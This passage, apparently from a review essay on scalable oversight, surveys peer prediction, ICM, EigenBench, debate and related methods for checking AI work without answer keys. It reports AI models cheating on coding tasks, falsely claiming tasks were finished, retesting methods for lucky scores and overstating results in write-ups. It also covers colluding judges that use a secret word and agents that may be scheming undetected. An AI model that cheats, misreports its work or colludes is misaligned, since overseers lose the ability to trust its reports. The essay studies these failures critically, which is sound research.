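*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) starts from a related limitation. The information two workers' answers give about each other can only understate the information one worker's answers give about the task. For example, a worker who is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions gives 0.37 units of information about the correct answer, but only 0.22 about the answer of an equally accurate worker whose errors are independent.

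Robertson's solution uses one worker and no peers. An evaluator takes an answer, asks the worker the same question again and counts the attempts until a matching answer appears. She then asks other questions, chosen at random, and counts how many it takes to get that answer again. If the first search takes $a$ attempts and the second takes $b$, the worker earns

$$\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{b-1}\right) - \left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{a-1}\right),$$

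where a bracket is zero if its search took one attempt. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the payment is 1.83. A worker who always writes "pass" matches at once in both searches and earns nothing. Averaged over many tasks, the payment equals the information that the answers contain about the task.

This removes the penalty for unusual knowledge, but an answer can be informative about the task without being correct. A model that always swapped yes and no would score as high as one that was always right, and a model that repeated each question back would get the maximum score.

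Peer prediction also only ranks participants. A total of 0.17 doesn't correspond to any level of accuracy, and the same model would get a different total in another group. Qiu and colleagues argue that a developer needs only rankings to judge whether a new version improves on the old one, and that many comparisons could be combined into ratings like those of chess players. Such ratings are still relative, so a clinic that learned that adviser B was the best of five would not know whether any of the five was safe to use.

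### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea within a single model. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), assumes that a model has already learned concepts such as truth from its training text. ICM searches for a set of labels that fit one such concept, and developers can then train the model on those labels.

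Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems true or false. For each solution $x_i$, the model estimates the probability of its label $y_i$ given all the other labelled solutions. ICM looks for labels that make

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labels}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

as large as possible, where $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Labelling every solution "true" would make the labels easy to predict. But two solutions that give different answers to the same problem can't both be right, so the second part penalises it.

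Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a solution, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the total worse, especially early on, so that the search doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

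The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake, deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the method again. On mathematics, a model trained on ICM's labels was 77.0% accurate, compared with 78.1% after training on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The second result suggests that the model could separate what is true from what people often say.

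ICM also did better than people on a task with an objective answer. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five people identified the man's post 60% of the time. The model trained on ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, as was one trained on the correct labels. In a larger test, the researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with ICM and used those labels to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with human labels, though it did worse on mathematics and coding.

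The method can find only concepts that are prominent in the model. When the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because its labels reflected the model's existing standard for a good poem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying version of this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tested related methods, including a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. When they used these methods to sort political statements by factual correctness, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than correctness.

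Popular belief can also be a coherent concept. If a model's training text usually gives 3 as the answer to the circle question, labels that follow popular belief may predict each other as well as labels that follow the truth. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that such methods may fail where consistent and prominent human beliefs are wrong. It also found that the near-tie with correct labels disappeared when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, probably because correct labels then taught the model something new.

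### Models that vote on which judges to trust

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have models judge each other. They designed the method for traits such as kindness, on which reasonable judges may disagree. One model compares two others' responses to a situation, using a written list of criteria, without knowing who wrote them. From many comparisons, the method works out $T_{ij}$, the share of its trust that judge $i$ gives to model $j$. Each model's score $t_j$ then satisfies

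$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij},$$

so a judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself has a high score.

Suppose models A and B each give 10% of their trust to model C, while C gives itself 60%. A simple average would give C a score of 27%. EigenBench gives it 20%, because A and B's low ratings of C reduce the weight of C's vote for itself. The method assumes that models with more of a trait are better at recognising it. Chang and colleagues consider this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking.

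EigenBench tests its method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models chose between each other's answers without seeing the answer key. The method put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.77.

The errors were concentrated among the stronger models. EigenBench put the four weakest in the right order, but it misordered 11 of the 36 pairs among the top nine. It ranked the most accurate model third and the third most accurate eighth. The result shows that models can separate strong models from weak ones without an answer key, but frontier developers need to compare strong models with each other.

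In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores that 12 AI agents gave each other correlated at 0.90 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.54 for the scores they gave themselves. Familiarity with the benchmark may have raised the correlation, according to the paper.

Kindness has no such key, so Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of seven people, some of whom also wrote the study. The people differed from each other about as much as they differed from the models. This supports using models in place of such judges, but it can't show that either group is right about what is kind.

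Chang and colleagues also tested collusion by telling some models to include a secret word in their responses and to prefer any response that contained it. The colluding models' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the ranking of the three honest models barely changed. The colluding models didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that a more forceful prompt would let a colluding majority dominate the ranking.

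## Testing methods meant for tasks nobody can check

Researchers can test EigenBench and every other method described so far only on questions with known answers, and then have to hope that the methods also work on questions without known answers. This matters a lot in alignment research, because AI companies want AI to do more of the work and people will have to judge the results.

### How a safety assessment can go wrong

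Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers align the next. Before the developer deploys a new agent, people and older agents produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the older agents is scheming.

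Like other alignment research, the assessment relies on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone must judge how well this evidence predicts the agent's behaviour after deployment.

People are systematically unreliable at this judgement, so an agent that learns from their approval will learn their mistakes. As with RLHF, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some may be errors people would be unlikely to make. For example, a research agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might never think to check the file's name.

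Agents can also produce far more research than people can. Suppose 5% of their results are wrong and reviewers catch four-fifths of the errors. An assessment that cites 100 results would then contain an average of one undetected error, while an assessment that cites 2,000 would contain 20. The developer might discover one of these errors only after deploying a dangerous agent.

Much of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. These reports show that current models produce misleading work, but people caught those cases, and nobody can make a similar count of the errors that reviewers miss.

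### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour. They give no numbers, but a simple model shows how large the effect of sharing a theory could be.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming before anyone studies it. Each study relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, a scheming agent is a third as likely to pass the study as one that isn't scheming. If it is false, both are equally likely to pass. One pass therefore multiplies the odds of scheming by

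$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.4.$$

If each study has its own assumption, and these fail independently, $k$ passes multiply the odds by $0.4^k$. If all the studies share one assumption, $k$ passes multiply them by

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^k + 0.1.$$

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if assumptions are separate | Chance of scheming if the assumption is shared |
|---|---|---|
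| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.1% |

The individual studies are equally good in both columns. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 9,500 if the studies' assumptions are separate and 1 in 11 if they are shared. Someone who mistook shared assumptions for separate ones would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of almost 900.

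More studies of the same kind can't reduce the chance below 9.1%. An eleventh study that relies on a different assumption, equally likely to be false, would reduce it to 3.8%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore look for evidence that could fail for different reasons.

This is difficult when nobody has noticed what the studies share. Checking them in pairs isn't enough, because three results can depend on each other even if no two of them do. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records how each one lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The developer could have an agent choose a few important studies, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

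### What experiments and proofs can settle

A year earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had taken a more hopeful view in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether its predictions come true or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can do little except think about the work.

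Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Developers could automate that part first, then use many automated researchers to test oversight methods, study how models behave on unfamiliar tasks and look for signs of scheming. This would make conceptual alignment research easier to judge, although he expects it to remain harder to judge than the rest. He doubts, for instance, that oversight techniques could easily help typical online crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

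The two views differ less than they may seem. An experiment can settle whether training raised a model's honesty score, but people still have to judge whether the score reflects honesty. Carlsmith expects further experiments to correct many bad judgements of this kind. Experiments can do so if a test that gives misleading results on powerful models also gives them on models weak enough to study safely. If the problem appears only in a more powerful model, the experiments will come too late.

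The best evidence that the measurable part can be automated comes from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on small models and sharing their results.

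Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another gets 20%, where an ordinary average would give 29%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall. Using the geometric mean makes it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single test.

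The agents' best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent team's score was the best of about 150 attempts. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The model it trained scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version.

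Chen and colleagues argue that this work avoids the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because methods are judged by their benchmark results. But people chose the benchmarks, and language models graded some of the answers. The team also had Claude Opus 4.8 review suspicious runs for cheating, and it confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601. Most of the 39 involved retesting the same method to try to get a lucky score. The same model did the research and the final review, so it could have missed some kinds of cheating in both roles.

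Their check for side effects shows how people can miss a problem when they read results one at a time. They rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, but each lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if the methods had no real effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would drop only once in 1,024 times. Several runs shared a model and all used the same 200 prompts, so ten drops by chance are more likely than that, but the pattern still suggests that the methods make models worse at following instructions.

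Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For the results to extend that far, the benchmarks would have to track how models behave in deployment, including behaviour that nobody has yet written a test for.

### Tasks that only experts can check

Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying out methods for harder research on similar tasks that have known answers. One option is a sandwiching task, in which laypeople attempt expert work. A good result would carry over if experts struggle with superhuman research for the same reasons that laypeople struggle with expert work. The reasons may differ, though, because a receptionist attempting a medical task lacks knowledge that doctors have, while a safety researcher may face a question nobody knows the answer to. The task should also include several pieces of evidence that depend on one another,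 since combining such evidence is a large part of what makes the harder research difficult.

The experts must also be right. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had clinicians answer 319 five-option questions from medical exams and review GPT-4's answers to them. The team chose questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them, according to the official key. The clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question and could search online, but individual clinicians agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned clinicians agreed with the key.

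Questions chosen because a model fails them are more likely to have wrong answer keys, as happened in Humanity's Last Exam, so some of these disagreements may come from errors in the key. Some may also arise because most of the clinicians trained in Britain, while the exam was American. But GPT-4 may have influenced the clinicians too. One clinician reviewed all 319 questions, and on the first 149 agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time and with the key 46%. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions, and on the rest this clinician agreed with GPT-4 and with the key equally often, 58% of the time. The other clinicians, who shared the second review, showed no such change.

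### Planted errors

An evaluator can instead hide known errors in otherwise sound work and count how many the reviewers find. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets for this purpose, in subjects including medicine, law and programming. Experts marked where each flawed solution went wrong. Some errors came from models' ordinary answers, and the team added others deliberately. For 191 of GPQA's science questions, specialists edited false solutions to fool a non-expert with internet access.

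When the location of an error is known, a stricter test can check whether the expert found it. GPT-4 gave flawed answers to 160 of the 222 medical questions with the most reliable answer keys. A clinician correctly judged whether an answer was sound or flawed 58% of the time. Rejecting every answer without reading it would have scored 72%, but would not have identified any errors. On a separate measure, the clinician identified the same problem as the reference annotation in only 34% of flawed answers. That measure may be too harsh, because an answer can contain more than one real mistake.

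Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose the clinic hides 100 errors in its adviser's treatment plans. The doctors find 90 of them, along with 45 errors that the adviser made itself. If the doctors find real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the adviser made about $45/0.9 = 50$ errors, and the doctors missed about five of them.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the doctors found only half of the adviser's own errors, the adviser made 90 and the doctors missed 45. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their errors may differ from those of a deceptive model. Wen and colleagues found with their detector for flawed programs that this difference can matter a great deal.

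### From easy problems to hard ones

If people can check only easy problems, developers might train a model on those and rely on it to handle hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with competition mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. They used solutions from levels 1 to 3 to train a reward model to judge whether each step and the final answer were right, then used it to judge solutions at every level.

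Such a reward model can be used to weight votes. Suppose a language model solves a problem five times. Three solutions give 12 and get scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, while two give 15 and get 0.8 and 0.7. The answer 12 would win a simple majority vote, but 15 wins by 1.5 to 0.7 when each vote is weighted by its score.

A 34-billion-parameter model that used the reward model to choose among up to 1,024 attempts per problem solved 52.5% of a test covering all five levels. Majority votes over 256 attempts had reached 43% to 46%. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts, but the reward model also improved results on the hard problems when the number of attempts was the same. The ability to judge solutions evidently transferred to harder problems to some extent.

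Later work suggests that training on easier problems has limits as a way to improve results on harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training helped less as the gap between training and test questions grew. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 small problems and measured problem size by the number of points and links in a graph. Every training method except ordinary fine-tuning on examples improved results on larger problems, but accuracy fell as the problems grew. The two findings are compatible because training can help with harder problems but help less as difficulty increases.

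These results would carry over if the decline continued at the same rate beyond the point where people can check the answers. One reason to expect the rate to change there is that a model trained on easy problems could learn to judge either what is right or what an expert would approve. These almost always coincide on easy problems, so the training can't separate them, but they differ when experts start to make mistakes. Sun and colleagues' hard problems wouldn't show which one the model had learned, because people can solve them and know the answers. A better test would use questions that experts once got wrong, such as those that the audits of FrontierMath corrected.

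Bowkis and colleagues raise a related problem with alignment research. A developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it learns to design better ones. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict their errors. The developer would need some other way to judge the tests the agent designs.

### Research that people have already finished

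Evaluators can use finished research as a realistic task with a known result, provided it appeared after the model's training data ends. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of them hadn't seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

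Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch AI could tell because it could measure how well the methods worked. On a fuzzy task, reviewers might have little to judge by except the write-up. The test also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could discover one.

Using unpublished research avoids this problem for a while. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. The original researchers know the subject better than almost anyone, but they may judge a different approach by how closely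 it resembles their own.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, because more research has appeared since then. Evaluators could also give an agent the notes and code from a half-finished project and compare its next steps with what the researchers did.

Such tests can cover only the questions that research has settled. Suppose later work settles 40 of 100 questions, and an agent had judged 36 of those correctly. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. We can expect the 90% accuracy it achieved on the settled questions to hold for the other 60 only if they are no harder, and they may have remained open because they are harder.

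### Testing debate

Debate is a proposed method for work that a judge can't evaluate alone. Two models argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't find the answer could still recognise the better case.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate always beat consultancy, in which one model argues alone for an assigned answer. A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline to beat. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped, but no more than letting the judge read the article. When the debaters were more capable than the judge but had the same information, debate helped little or not at all.

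The second situation, where the judge lacks a skill, is closer to supervising a superhuman model. Debaters can make up for text the judge hasn't read by quoting it, since the judge can verify the quotation, but they can't make up for a missing skill that way. The experiment also used models that hadn't been trained for debate. Its results might understate what debate can do, because the theoretical guarantees apply only after training has taught both debaters to play the game well.

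### Whether telling the truth pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judges' accuracy is the wrong measure, since a judge who defers to the model can score well. In a trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge could have scored over 90% by always believing it.

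They propose the *agent score difference* (ASD), which measures how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The researchers run the method twice on each question. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and $p_F$ the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that instead. Then

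$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the clinic's doctor gives the right drug a probability of 0.8 when the adviser argues for it, and the wrong drug 0.6 when the adviser argues for that, the difference in log probability is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 = 0.29$. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. A doctor who believes everything gives a probability of 1 in both cases, and the difference is zero. Training the adviser on that doctor's approval would reward honest and dishonest advice equally.

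Accuracy still shows whether a method improves today's answers, while ASD measures whether training a model on the judge's approval would push it towards the truth.

For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to $2(p_T - p_F)$, so the result lies between −2 and 2.

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
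| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Consultancy did much worse than the unaided judge, apparently because the consultant could persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Debate rewarded honesty most, but its lead over the unaided judge was modest. The experiment used only 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

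The unaided judge's high score shows how much these questions differ from the hard-to-supervise tasks that matter. Here the judge already tends to believe the truth, so a model gains by being honest. On a hard-to-supervise task, the judge may lean towards the falsehood. If the judge starts by giving the truth a probability of 0.3 and the falsehood 0.7, the unaided score is −0.8, and a debate must overcome that bias before the model gains from honesty.

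For the measure to carry over, models told to argue for a falsehood must also behave like models that deceive on their own initiative. A good average could still hide a few questions on which lying works better than telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest examining the worst cases as well, since a single deception could be catastrophic. But researchers need an answer key to calculate any of these scores, because they have to know which argument was true.

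### Models that settle their own disagreements

In debate, neither side may concede. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets models change their answers. Two models that disagree look for the *crux*, the specific claim or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five rounds. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

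The researchers tested this with two pairs of models, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in the pair got right at first.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate arguments, no discussion | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
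| Better model alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate was a weak baseline here. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, and always accepting the better model's first answer would have scored 64.6%, higher than either method. Only the second pair of models scored higher by discussing the question than its stronger model did alone.

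The judge had little effect on the result. In the cases where Jiang and colleagues recorded its choices, it accepted the models' agreed answer 605 times out of 607, whether or not that answer was right. The result therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models persuaded each other of the right answer. GPT-4o, for example, adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, going from wrong to right in 50% of all its moves and from right to wrong in 36%.

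Jiang and colleagues assume that the models argue honestly, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. Their results also depend on selecting questions for which one of the two answers was right. They needed the answer key both to select those questions and to find out which model was better. Someone supervising research that nobody can check would know only that two models had disagreed and then agreed. The models might have reached the right answer, one might have talked the other out of it, or both might have been wrong from the start.
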